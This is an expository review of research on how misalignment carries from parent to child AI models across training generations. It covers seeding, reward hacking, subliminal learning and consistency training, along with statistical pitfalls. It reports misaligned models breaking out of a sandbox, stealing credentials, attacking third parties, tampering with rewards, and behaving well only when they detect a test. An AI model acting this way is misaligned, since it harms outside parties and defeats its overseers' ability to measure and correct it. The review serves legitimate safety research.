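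Researchers can also vary the length of training. Betley and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B every ten training steps. Models trained on insecure code began to diverge from those trained on secure code after about forty steps, and the probability they assigned to misaligned choices then rose steadily. One run can therefore supply parents with different degrees of misalignment, although they all share any chance effects of that run.

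Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, instead varied the number of training examples. They seeded models with one of seven traits, ranging from superstitious optimism to misanthropy, and had another model score the answers to twelve questions per trait from 1 to 100. The number of examples can be changed by as little as one, but a small change may not have a small effect. In some settings, chains that started from 24 examples of the optimism trait grew stronger in it, whereas chains that started from 26 lost it, and the growth did not return when the team retrained the 24-example starting model. The scoring is also much coarser than the control over examples, because the team counted a trait as amplified only if its score rose by at least 15 points, to avoid mistaking noise for amplification.

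The smoothest dial works on the weights directly. If W₀ holds the original model's weights and W₁ those of a fully seeded one, then

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

gives a model for any q between 0 and 1. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, recommend this blending because it also preserves general ability that the seeding damaged. ("Model organism" is the field's name for a model with a deliberately planted behaviour.) The dial is continuous in the weights, but the behaviour may still change abruptly. Whichever dial researchers choose, they should plot the child's error against the parent's measured error, never against the dose.

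### Faulty rewards and documents about misbehaving AIs

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. If the grading has loopholes, the model may learn to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. To learn what this does to a large model, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*) trained one the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. They consider the result, Hacker Opus, a plausible picture of what a real training run would produce if Anthropic had not invested heavily in preventing such cheating.

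They measured its behaviour mostly in simulations. In one security test, it broke out of its confined workspace, stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to get an answer key. It attacked third parties even after describing them as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave advice on building bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader. The checkpoint this training started from never made an unauthorised attack.

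The starting checkpoint and the finished model provide two levels of misalignment. Saving checkpoints between them or varying the number of faulty environments could provide more, but the levels may be very unevenly spaced. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of an earlier experiment in which a model picked up other bad behaviours, including sabotaging research, exactly when it learned to reward hack. If misalignment appears that suddenly, hardly any checkpoints will have an intermediate level of it.

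Another way to shift a model's alignment is to train it on documents about AIs that misbehave. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested this on a model similar in size to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. After general pretraining, one copy was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose a misaligned action, another on the same number about AIs that chose an aligned one, and a third on neither. All three then went through the same reasoning and coding training, with no safety training.

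On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the three models scored in the expected order. The differences faded on tests less closely related to them. The copy trained on documents about good AIs and the copy trained on documents about misbehaving AIs scored about the same on most conversational tests, and all three models were indistinguishable on average on tests of independent action. On one benchmark, the copy trained on misbehaving AIs did better than the one trained on good AIs. The experiment tested only one amount of training text, about 340 million tokens (word fragments), and OpenAI acknowledges that this may have been too little.

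Whether this counts as displacing a parent depends on where a generation begins. If the copies are the parents and the later training is the step that produces their children, then all three went through the same step. The experiment then shows one link of a continued chain, though the parents write no data. If a developer put such documents into every generation, the documents would be part of the procedure, not a displacement. If a researcher wanted the finished models as parents, the displacement mostly failed, because later training removed most of it before the parents had any children.

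### When a displacement fails

Discarding parents that barely moved biases the map in two ways, in opposite directions. Researchers are tempted to discard them because a parent at 0.05 seems to add little to a study of large errors.

One false restoring force comes from errors in the tests. Suppose that seeding many models gives them true errors with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, that the test adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the researchers keep only models scoring above 0.6. About a third pass. Their scores average 0.75, but their true errors average only 0.70, because some passed only when noise raised their scores. If the procedure corrected nothing, their children would also average 0.70 and would appear to have recovered by 0.05. To remove this effect, the researchers can test the chosen parents again and use only the new scores.

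The other bias arises if models that resist seeding also resist inheriting faults. Suppose half the models are firm and pass on 40% of their error to a child, while the other half are pliable and pass on 90%. The same dose of seeding raises error to 0.8 in the pliable models but only 0.1 in the firm ones. If researchers discard every model below 0.5, they keep only the pliable parents, whose children average 0.72. If they had instead raised the dose until the firm models also reached 0.8, the firm models' children would have averaged 0.32, and all the children together 0.52. Discarding the weakly seeded models therefore makes the average drop in error from parent to child 0.08 instead of 0.28.

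When some patients don't take their pills, medical statisticians often still compare patients by the treatment they were assigned. Researchers can likewise compare children by the dose their parents received, without leaving any parent out. In the example, the dosed parents average 0.45 and their children 0.38, so parents pass on about 84% of the added error. Random errors in the tests don't distort this estimate, because the dose was fixed beforehand. The estimate is still higher than 65%, the plain average of 40% and 90%, because the pliable models account for most of the added error.

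When fine-tuning fails to shift a model's alignment, the failure may also have more to do with the training method than with the model. Among the models that Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned, Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed on any dataset, and its overall misalignment rate went from 0.135 to 0.137. The researchers suspect that its unusual architecture is the reason. They trained small add-on matrices instead of the full weights, and in 48 of the model's 64 layers these matrices didn't alter the part that carries information between words. Another kind of training might have shifted the model easily. But if the succession procedure trains children with the same add-ons, a child of that type will also be hard to shift, so the map should include this result.

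### What equal scores can hide

A seeded model is useful only if it behaves as a parent in the same way as a model that drifted to the same alignment error. Depending on the mix of questions, Hacker Opus and the insecure-code models could get the same error even though they misbehave in different situations. Hacker Opus appeared aligned in tests with no clear grader or where misbehaving would not earn a high reward, and Qi and colleagues found no sign of self-preservation or research sabotage. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which compared the two kinds of model, points out that Hacker Opus refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot but could be brought to do so once a grader was clearly visible. The insecure-code models misbehave in many kinds of settings.

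How such a parent would treat its successor depends on whether its work is graded. It may cheat if an automatic checker scores the training examples it writes, but it may write them honestly if it sees no grader.

Dubiński and colleagues use the term *conditional misalignment* for misbehaviour that needs a cue from the training data. They trained models on recipes that contained poison only when the dish included fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer to an ordinary question about making money quickly, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned the maritime industry. It also gave no misaligned answers to a question about boredom on a road trip, compared with 8.7% when the question was about a fishing trip. A parent seeded with diluted insecure code could likewise give almost no misaligned answers to general questions but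 misbehave when writing code for its successor. The tests used to set x should therefore resemble the tasks that the parent performs in the succession procedure.

Even without cues, a single misalignment rate can hide differences between behaviours. Domingues and colleagues scored their 104 fine-tuned models on eight behaviours, such as deception, sycophancy and discrimination, and also on the eight general questions that most studies use. When two models had identical rates on the general questions, their scores on the behaviour that differed most were a median of 0.28 apart, four times what resampling the test items would produce. Fine-tuning on the usual insecure-code data gave an average rate of zero on the general questions across the eight models, but raised discrimination by 0.18. However, the rate on the general questions tracked the overall size of the change well, with a rank correlation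 of 0.84.

Two models can look equal under one prompt and differ under another. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, two fine-tuned models each found about 35% of the exploits in a test when told to look for them. When not told, one used exploits in about 25% of cases and the other in fewer than 5%. Seeding can also damage a model's general ability. Wang and colleagues show two models that both display a planted behaviour 71% of the time, but one answers ordinary questions normally and the other repeats itself. The second model's children could be worse simply because it writes poor training data.

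Seeding may also leave marks that drift does not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that narrow training leaves readable signs in a network's internal activity, and that mixing in unrelated conversations weakens these signs while much of the misalignment persists. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted harmless quirks by seven training methods and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often. Tools that read the network's internals still succeeded far more often with some versions than with others. Often among the hardest to read was a version whose quirk came from altering the developers' original training data, which is closer to how a natural fault would arise. If a succession procedure includes such inspection, it may catch seeded parents but miss drifted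 ones, and the map would then overstate how much correction a drifted lineage would get.

Planted misalignment can also be easy to remove. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 35 training steps on secure code lowered a misaligned GPT-4o's score on the misalignment test almost to zero. A continued chain started from such a model would probably recover fast. After Dubiński and colleagues trained insecure-code models on 10,000 examples of good conversation, the models' scores recovered, but some still misbehaved when a prompt contained code-related cues.

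Some evidence suggests that different seeds share an internal change. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites earlier work in which separately trained misaligned models shifted in nearly the same internal direction, and argues that this direction exists before seeding. In OpenAI's study, the activity of one feature, called a toxic persona, was enough to distinguish aligned from misaligned models. That activity also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero, so it might detect small shifts that the score misses. If natural drift moves models in the same direction, a seeded model is a fair substitute for one that drifted naturally. Hacker Opus is a reason to doubt this, because its misbehaviour depends on the grader.

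### Two checks

To test directly whether alignment error is all that matters about a parent, researchers take a seeded model and a drifted one with the same score and run the same succession procedure from each several times. If it is, the two sets of children should have the same average score.

With generation noise of 0.05 and ten children from each parent, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.022. Matching the parents is harder. The cubic map 0.6x + 0.4x³ has a slope of 1.37 at 0.8, so if the parents' true errors differ by 0.05, their children's average errors will differ by about 0.07 even if seeding has no effect. Testing the two parents many more times would therefore help more than training more children.

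They also need a drifted model, and a lineage with a spread of 0.0625 will never produce one at 0.8. Older accidents and unfinished training runs are possible sources. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied saved checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that had no safety training, and found that the later ones increasingly did whatever they believed a grader would reward, a tendency nobody had seeded. But developers can overlook such cases. Anthropic identified a January 2026 security incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 only in August, because its first search of the records had missed the transcripts. If the only drifted models available have small errors, agreement between the children shows that seeds are good substitutes at small errors, but it remains an assumption that they are good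 substitutes at larger ones.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) provides the closest published evidence, and it is discouraging. The study used synthetic documents to implant a belief meant to stop reward hacking from spreading into wider misbehaviour. The models passed behavioural tests of whether they held the belief, but later reinforcement learning still made them more misaligned, so the tests were a poor guide to the effects of further training. Addressing the problem in the training prompts instead reduced the misalignment. The documents did steer later training when they taught a new association rather than overriding an old one, so how well such tests predict the effects of training may depend on what researchers implant.

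The other check needs no drifted model. Researchers follow a chain for two generations and ask whether a grandchild's score, given its parent's score, still depends on the grandparent's. If it does, something passed down the chain that the parent's score missed. Suppose a test captures one part of a fault, x, and misses another part, h, and that each generation follows

x′ = 0.5x + 0.3h and h′ = 0.9h.

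| Hidden fault in grandparent | Grandparent's score | Parent's score | Grandchild's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.54 |

The parents are indistinguishable on the test, but the grandchildren are not. No curve f(x) can describe both families.

Hidden misalignment can survive even in a restarted chain. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned parent wrote only sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining numbers could still make a child misaligned. Owain Evans described a related experiment to Qureshi (2026), in which a preference for owls passed through numbers in the same way. The effect was strongest when parent and child descended from the same base model, as they do in a restarted chain.

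Test errors can look like a hidden fault. If the parent's score is inexact, the grandparent's score adds information about the parent's true error, so a statistical fit will give it some weight. In the undisturbed lineage with a test error of 0.05, a straight-line fit gives the parent a weight of 0.33 and the grandparent 0.10, when the true weights are 0.6 and 0. Testing each parent many times and averaging the results reduces this false dependence on the grandparent. The check can also miss a real fault that stays hidden for more than two generations, for instance one that appears only with a cue that none of the tests contain.

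If either check fails, researchers need more than one number per model. They could score the eight behaviours separately, and the succession map would then give eight child scores from eight parent scores. The local slope would become a table of 64 numbers, one for the effect of each parent behaviour on each child behaviour. Estimating that table would take far more seeded models, and those models would have to differ in their kind of misalignment as well as the dose.

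### Models that notice the test, and maps that move

A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, which would make its measured error too low. Højmark and colleagues point out that an aligned model and a reward-seeking one can behave identically when graded. They try to tell the two apart by fine-tuning two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, to change each copy's beliefs about its grader. In one set, the grader rewards a certain coding style and the developer prefers the opposite. In the other, the preferences are swapped. If each copy writes in the style its grader rewards, the model is seeking reward.

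Seeded models helped to validate the method. The researchers trained three models, each to flatter a known authority (the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership), and on short Python tasks each model's largest gap favoured the authority it had been trained to flatter. A model that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack had a gap of 86 points in the grader's favour, against 33 for the unmodified version. The same measurement on late o3 checkpoints showed that their honesty depended heavily on whether they believed the grader rewarded it. Such a gap could serve as another score for each parent, alongside x.

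Evaluation awareness distorts the map differently depending on which models have it. If only the parent hides its misalignment during tests, its score on the horizontal axis will be near zero while the child's score on the vertical axis is high, and researchers may mistake the jump for generation noise. If the child also learns to hide its misalignment, both scores will be low and the lineage will look aligned.

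Seeding today's models also cannot settle the earlier worry that the map changes as models grow more capable. Even the amount of misalignment that the same seeding produces varies between models. Betley and colleagues found almost no emergent misalignment in weaker models, but found it in about 20% of GPT-4o's answers and about 50% of GPT-4.1's. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size in their eight models, and the two most recently released were the least affected. Evans told Qureshi that the effect of model strength is not well understood, though larger models do not seem to be immune and can do more damage once misaligned.

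The map can change without any sign near the fixed point. In the family f(x) = 0.6x + cx³, the edge of the basin of zero lies at √(0.4/c). If c rises from 0.4 to 1.6 as models become more capable, the edge moves from 1 to 0.5 while the slope at zero stays at 0.6. A parent at 0.8 is then inside the basin at the start but outside it at the end. To detect this change early, researchers would have to make new parents at each level of capability, score them, and compare the children of equally misaligned parents across levels.

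## Measuring one generation from many starting points

With parents at many levels of alignment error, researchers can run the succession procedure once from each and plot each child's error against its parent's. Each pair gives one noisy point on the succession map. The children don't depend on one another, so researchers can train them all at the same time.

### Drawing the curve

Suppose the true map is again the cubic one, 0.6x + 0.4x³, and researchers train ten children from each of seven parents, with errors of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1.2. With generation noise of 0.05, the average error of ten children is accurate to about 0.016. Subtracting this average from the parent's error gives the restoring force, which is about 0.08 for the parent at 0.2, 0.15 at 0.6, 0.12 at 0.8, zero at 1 and −0.21 at 1.2. The force changes sign at the basin edge, 1, but starts to weaken at about 0.58.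 A weakening force is therefore an early warning of an edge, though the force can also level off without reaching zero.

A straight line can cross the diagonal only once, so it can show a stable fixed point or an edge, but not both. The best line through the seven averages has a slope of 1.14 and crosses the diagonal at 0.87. It puts the edge too close and has no stable fixed point.

Researchers can avoid choosing a shape in advance by fitting the curve locally. To estimate its height at 0.8, they fit a straight line to the parents in a window around that point, such as 0.6 to 1.0, and take the line's height at 0.8. They then move the window along to estimate the next point. A wider window averages away more noise but smooths out real bends. With evenly spaced parents, a window that reaches 0.4 to either side moves the apparent edge of this map from 1 to 0.92.

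To choose the width, researchers can leave out one parent at a time, along with all its children, and see how well the remaining data predict them. They have to leave out whole families because siblings share their parent's peculiarities. For the same reason, researchers usually learn more about the curve at a given level from five parents with two children each than from one parent with ten.

The accuracy of the edge's estimated position also depends on how steeply the curve crosses the diagonal. If the slope there is m and the children's average is uncertain by e, the edge's position is uncertain by e/(m − 1). The cubic map has a slope of 1.8 at its edge, so an uncertainty of 0.016 in the children's average becomes 0.02 in the edge's position. With a slope of 1.1, it would become 0.16.

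### How copying can look like correction

All this assumes that the tests score the parents accurately. Suppose they don't, and suppose the procedure corrects nothing, so that every child has exactly its parent's true error. The parents' true errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the test adds a random error with a standard deviation of 5. The slope should be 1, but a straight-line fit gives

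true slope × (variance of true errors) / (variance of true errors + variance of test errors) = 1 × 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8.

Extreme parent scores are partly due to luck. Parents that score 20 points above average are really about 16 points above it, and so are their children, so the procedure appears to have removed 4 points of error. Likewise, parents that score 20 points below average have children about 16 points below. Errors therefore seem to converge on the parents' average from both sides, as they would around a stable fixed point. Taken at face value, the slope of 0.8 between parents' and children's scores implies that a fault halves in about three generations, when in fact it would never shrink.

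One check is to repeat the experiment with a worse set of parents. A false fixed point moves with the parents' average, while a real one stays where it was. Random errors in the children's scores don't create a false fixed point, because they scatter the points vertically without tilting the line.

Test errors distort the bends in a curve even more than its slope. Suppose the parents' true errors on the cubic map follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the test errors have a standard deviation of 0.25. The cubic term in the plot then shrinks to about half its true size, and the apparent edge of the basin moves from 1 to 1.52, so the basin looks about 50% wider than it is.

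If a parent misbehaves in 20% of its answers, a score based on 64 answers has a test error of about 5 points. With 1,600 answers, the error falls to 1 point and the slope in the first example rises to 0.99. But repeating the same few questions does not remove the error that comes from the choice of questions.

### Separate questions and assigned doses

One remedy is to score each parent twice, on separate sets of questions. The random errors in the two scores are then unrelated, so the covariance of the scores, which measures how far they vary together, reflects only the true differences between parents. The corrected slope is

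covariance of child's score with parent's first score / covariance of parent's two scores = 100/100 = 1.

The ordinary fit is wrong because it divides by the variance of a single score, which is 125. For a curve, researchers can use the ratio 100/125 to move every parent's score a fifth of the way towards the average before plotting it. In the cubic example, this brings the apparent edge from 1.52 back to 0.92, which is inexact but errs on the cautious side.

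The two sets must not share questions, since a parent that happens to do badly on a shared question would get a worse score both times. Children need a third set, because they may inherit their parent's habits on particular questions. If one AI judge marks everything and is biased against a parent's style, both scores will also be worse, so it helps to use different judges.

The other remedy is to compare children by their parents' assigned doses, as with the weakly seeded parents earlier. Statisticians call a dose used this way an *instrument*, because it shifts the parent's error but is unrelated to the test's mistakes. Suppose researchers give twenty parents a low dose and twenty a high one, and the groups average 20 and 40 points. If their children also average 20 and 40, the slope is 20/20 = 1. With test errors and generation noise of 5 points each, the slope's standard error is about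 0.11.

Two doses give only one slope, so measuring a curve takes more than two. Parents given the same dose should also end up close together, because spread among them shifts their children's average wherever the curve bends. At 0.8 on the cubic map, where the curve bends upwards, a spread of 0.2 raises that average by about 0.04.

The method fails if the dose affects children by any route other than the parent's measured error, for example by making the parent a worse writer. Researchers can test for this by seeding one group of parents with bad health advice and another with insecure code. If the two groups give different slopes over the same range of parent scores, at least one kind of seeding affects the children by another route.

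### Training models to agree with themselves

The UK AI Security Institute published a large set of one-generation experiments in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. David Africa and Arathi Mani used open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to make 108 seeded models, each with one of four failures. The reward hackers exploited weak grading, and the models with emergent misalignment had learned from risky financial advice. The sycophantic models were trained to confirm users' correct answers to maths problems, and then confirmed wrong ones too. The last group had learned a spurious correlation, rating restaurant reviews as positive because the reviews mentioned ambience.

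Africa and Mani then applied *consistency training*, which trains a model to agree with itself. In five of the seven methods, the model writes its own training answers:

- Self-confidence keeps the answer to which the model gives the highest probability, out of three.
- Diverse decoding generates three answers by different sampling rules, and a separate ranking model picks one.
- Multi-view consistency keeps an answer only if the model gives an equivalent one in another format.
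- Self-refinement has the model revise its first draft.
- Self-rewarding has the model grade its answer and attaches the grade.

The other two methods use pairs of prompts, one of which contains a cue that invites the failure. They train the model to respond to the prompt with the cue as it would to the one without it, by matching either its outputs or its internal activations. In every run the seeded model continued training from its own weights, so each run is one generation of a continued chain. The table shows changes in percentage points.

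| Failure | Average rate before | Change, five self-labelling methods | Change, matching activations | Change, matching outputs | Runs in which the failure fell, all methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 | 63% of 175 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 | 72% of 160 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 | 50% of 173 |
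| Sycophancy | 77.6% | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 | 25% of 174 |

Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but made sycophancy worse in three out of four runs. Results varied widely. For example, diverse decoding cut reward hacking by 27.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 28.6. The large effects of the two matching methods may partly reflect damage to the models, which afterwards scored 28% and 26% on a general-knowledge test where guessing gives 25%. Models trained with the self-labelling methods scored about 52%.

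Some of the methods generate several answers and train on the one with the highest score. Proposition 3.2 of the paper describes when this selection makes the training answers worse. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is misaligned. If η never falls as s rises, the chosen answer is misaligned at least as often as a random one, and taking more candidates can only raise that rate. If η never rises, selection helps instead. The proof rests on the fact that the highest of k independent scores tends to be higher than a single score, since

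P(highest of k scores ≤ t) = P(one score ≤ t)ᵏ.

For example, suppose half of a model's answers score high and half score low, and 60% of the high-scoring answers and 40% of the low-scoring ones are misaligned. A random answer is misaligned 50% of the time. With three candidates, the chance that at least one scores high is 7/8, so the chosen answer is misaligned 57.5% of the time. Even with a thousand candidates, the rate could not exceed 60%, because selection can't raise it above the highest value of η.

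In the experiments, η usually varied by less than 10 points across the range of scores, so selection could have changed the training answers only slightly. Yet the trained models often changed a great deal, and much of the effect remained when selection was removed. In a separate test on one 8-billion-parameter model, self-rewarding reduced reward hacking by 22% when the model wrote a single answer per prompt, but did not reduce it when the model chose among eight.

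Africa and Mani conclude that the main driver is probably a shift in the kind of text the model trains on, though they don't have a full causal account. Sycophancy may be an exception. Plain training on one answer per prompt barely changed it on average (−0.7 points), while self-confidence raised it by 4.2 points and self-refinement by 7.8. But only one of the direct comparisons with plain training was statistically significant.

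The most useful result for a succession map is that error can fall for one kind of failure and rise for another, even when both start at nearly the same rate. Under the self-labelling methods, reward hackers went from 76% to about 67%, while sycophants went from 78% to about 82%. The map therefore needs a separate curve for each kind of failure.

The curves also seem to change with scale. In the 70-billion-parameter models, all ten self-labelling runs on reward hacking made it worse, by 23 points on average, although the same methods had usually reduced it in smaller models. Each combination of model and method had only one run at that scale.

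The study does not show the shape of any curve, because it reports only the parents' average rate for each failure and leaves out runs in which the seeding didn't work. Africa and Mani released their code, so others could rerun the experiments and plot each child against its parent, but they would have to allow for test error. The reward-hacking test has 24 tasks. If each parent attempted every task once, its score could have a random error of up to 9 points, while the parents' scores had a spread of only 13 points. Even if the children copied their parents exactly, the plot could then have a slope of 0.54 instead of 1.

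One comparison between studies does suggest a basin edge. Irpan and colleagues earlier reported that the two matching methods *reduce* sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute their different result to the starting point. The earlier study used ordinary aligned models, which mostly answered honestly without the cue, so matching those answers reinforced honesty. The seeded models were already sycophantic without the cue, so matching reinforced sycophancy. If a procedure improves good parents and worsens bad ones, there is a basin edge somewhere between them. However, the two studies used different models and data, and nobody has tested the procedure on parents in between.

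### From a misaligned teacher to its student

Consistency training uses a model's answers to questions related to its fault, but a fault can also pass through unrelated data, as in the number-sequence experiments described earlier. Alex Cloud and colleagues released those experiments in 2025 and published them in *Nature* in 2026. They call this effect *subliminal learning*. It can happen in *distillation*, in which developers train a student model (the child) on the output of a teacher model (the parent). When Cloud and colleagues told a GPT-4.1 teacher to have a favourite animal or tree, a student trained on its numbers named that favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of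 numbers.

Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* reports that the student of a misaligned teacher proposed eliminating humanity when the researchers asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Cloud and colleagues warned that a model misaligned at any point in development might pass its misalignment on to later versions, even if developers remove every overt sign of it from the data.

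*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) repeats the neutral-teacher comparison in open models, using control students trained identically on the output of an unprompted model. The effect can be hard to produce. Africa and Mani had planned to include subliminal learning as a fifth failure but dropped it after fewer than five of 25 attempts produced a measurable preference.

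Cloud and colleagues also have a theory of why a shared base model strengthens the effect. They argue that if teacher and student start from the same weights, a training step that imitates the teacher's output on any subject also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed that a shared base isn't strictly necessary. They trained small models on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students preferred the animal more strongly than every control student, and the median gain among those 97% was 35 points. When the two differed in both their initial weights and the order of their training data, the share was 19% and the median gain was 0.8 points.

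The advantage of a shared base largely disappeared under *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next word. The trait passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all of a model's weights rather than using LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices. This contradicts the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

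Tang and colleagues also trained teachers to prefer bears, using documents that stated the preference either at the beginning or at the end. The two sets of teachers were about equally biased, but those trained on documents with the statement at the beginning passed on much less of the bias. Writing the statements in the first person strengthened the teacher's preference but weakened its student's. This complicates succession maps, because parents with equal scores can differ in how much they pass on, even when the trait is as simple as a favourite animal.

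*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) came closer to the design described here, with parents at three levels of alignment. Tang and Yen trained one copy of a Qwen model to accept risks to people when pursuing a business goal and another to avoid them, and kept a third copy unmodified. All three parents answered the same science and reasoning questions. The children started from other base models and were trained only on the parents' correct answers. The table gives the share of test scenarios in which each model failed to avoid the harm.

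| Parent | Parent's rate | Qwen2.5-7B child | Granite-4.1-8B child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-avoiding | 43.7% | 41.3% | 48.5% |
| Unmodified | 49.4% | 54.4% | 55.3% |
| Harm-accepting | 75.1% | 69.0% | 72.0% |

The children rank in the same order as their parents. Between the unmodified and harm-accepting parents, the slope is 0.57 for the Qwen child and 0.65 for the Granite child. It would be unwise to infer more from these points. For the Qwen child, the three points lie below, above and below the diagonal, which would put a basin edge between 43.7% and 49.4%, but that edge depends on a gap of less than 6 points between two parents, with one child from each. A second set of parents, made from a Mistral model, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

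When Tang and Yen also gave the children general safety training based on pairs of better and worse answers, harmful choices fell for all of them. The slope dropped from 0.65 to 0.27 for the Granite child, but only from 0.57 to 0.50 for the Qwen child. For Qwen, the training mostly lowered the whole curve and left the child's dependence on its parent almost unchanged.

The most extensive pairs of parent and child rates come from Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They seeded parents with bad answers in one of four kinds of task, and started each child from the same aligned model as its parent. The children then trained on harmless prompts in three ways. In ordinary fine-tuning they copied the parent's text, after a judge had removed any answers that looked misaligned. In off-policy distillation they also matched the parent's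 full probabilities for each next word of that text. In on-policy distillation they wrote the text themselves, and the parent only rated the likelihood of their words. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, as percentages of misaligned answers, were:

| Task used to seed the parent | Parent | Child, fine-tuning | Child, off-policy | Child, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 22.7 | 15.4 | 18.6 | 17.7 |
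| Critique | 56.7 | 28.4 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| Advice | 59.6 | 33.7 | 45.7 | 46.5 |
| Tutoring | 69.4 | 41.5 | 54.9 | 59.2 |

Every child is less misaligned than its parent, so all the points lie below the diagonal. Straight lines fitted to them have slopes of 0.52 for fine-tuning, 0.75 for off-policy distillation and 0.84 for on-policy distillation. In the on-policy column, the restoring force rises from 5 points to 15 and then falls to 13 and 10 as the parents get worse. The same rise and fall appears in the OLMo model that Askin and colleagues also tested. This could be an early sign of an edge, but the parents differ in the kind of fault as well as its size, and tutoring faults may pass on more easily. Seeding misalignment through one task at several doses would distinguish the two explanations.

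The choice of prompts matters as much as the training method. In a related test, the parents averaged 83.3%. Their fine-tuned children averaged 57.6% when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects and 25.6% when they were maths problems, even though the maths set had more than six times as many answers. The unseeded model scored 6.7%. A developer who switches to maths data would therefore get a much lower curve from the same parents.

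Askin and colleagues also reversed the experiment by giving misaligned students an aligned teacher. All three methods returned the students almost to the original model's level, whereas misaligned teachers had moved aligned students only part of the way towards the teachers' level. The researchers suggest that the models' earlier safety training may explain the difference. In a continued chain, the parent's weights would also be misaligned. The curves in the table all start from an aligned model, so they could make correction look easier than it is.

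## Following seeded chains over many generations

Researchers can extrapolate from a one-generation result. If a child keeps 52% of its parent's excess error (a slope of 0.52), the grandchild should keep 27% of it, and less than 4% should remain after five generations. This forecast assumes that every step works like the first, which researchers can check only by training the later generations. These must be trained one after another, so a chain takes longer than a batch of siblings, but it can reveal effects too small to see in one generation. For example, slopes of 0.99 and 1.01 look the same after one generation, but after fifty, the excess error is about 60% of its original size with a slope of 0.99 and about 164% with a slope of 1.01.

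### Seven traits and three kinds of training

Roe and colleagues evaluated more than a thousand models in seeded chains. They studied seven traits: mystical bliss, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and misalignment in the form of risky financial advice. For each model and trait, they searched for the smallest number of seed examples that pushed the trait score past each of five thresholds (5, 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100), so the chains could start from several levels.

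In chat training, the current model answers open-ended questions about work, health and personal dilemmas, and a fresh copy of the original model trains on the answers. Document training works the same way, except that the model continues neutral openings, such as a headline about a teenager winning a science competition. Both produce restarted chains. Preference training teaches the model to favour the answer from the latest model in the chain over the original model's answer to the same question. This imitates a company whose users always prefer the newest version. The main preference experiment used a continued chain.

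The 15-point threshold for amplification applies only from the fourth round onwards. If s(M) is a model's trait score and Mⱼ is the model after j rounds of training, a run counts as amplified when

max over j ≥ 4 of [s(Mⱼ) − s(M_seed)] ≥ 15.

This rule can't register growth in a chain that starts above 85, because scores stop at 100.

Traits mostly held steady or faded in chat training. When each generation trained on 250 or 1,000 answers, bliss stayed near its starting level, and with enough seed examples it lasted at least 20 generations without growing. Traits grew only with particular combinations of small datasets. In document training, the trait grew in 12 of 270 runs, five each for bliss and Nvidia pessimism and two for misalignment. In Qwen3-32B, misalignment grew when each generation trained on 30 documents, but held steady or faded with 50.

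In continued preference training, superstitious optimism grew across a wide range of settings. Bliss also grew strongly, misanthropy moderately, and misalignment hardly at all. When the team instead restarted every generation from the original model, the growth appeared only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and it stopped after the second round.

The training method helps explain the difference. Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which minimises, for each pair of answers,

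−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))]).

Here y⁺ is the favoured answer and y⁻ the rejected one, π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π_ref is the probability that a fixed reference model gives to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. The reference is always the model from which the round starts, which in a continued chain is the parent. Every round therefore begins with both ratios equal to 1, and the penalty doesn't count how far earlier rounds moved the chain from the original model.

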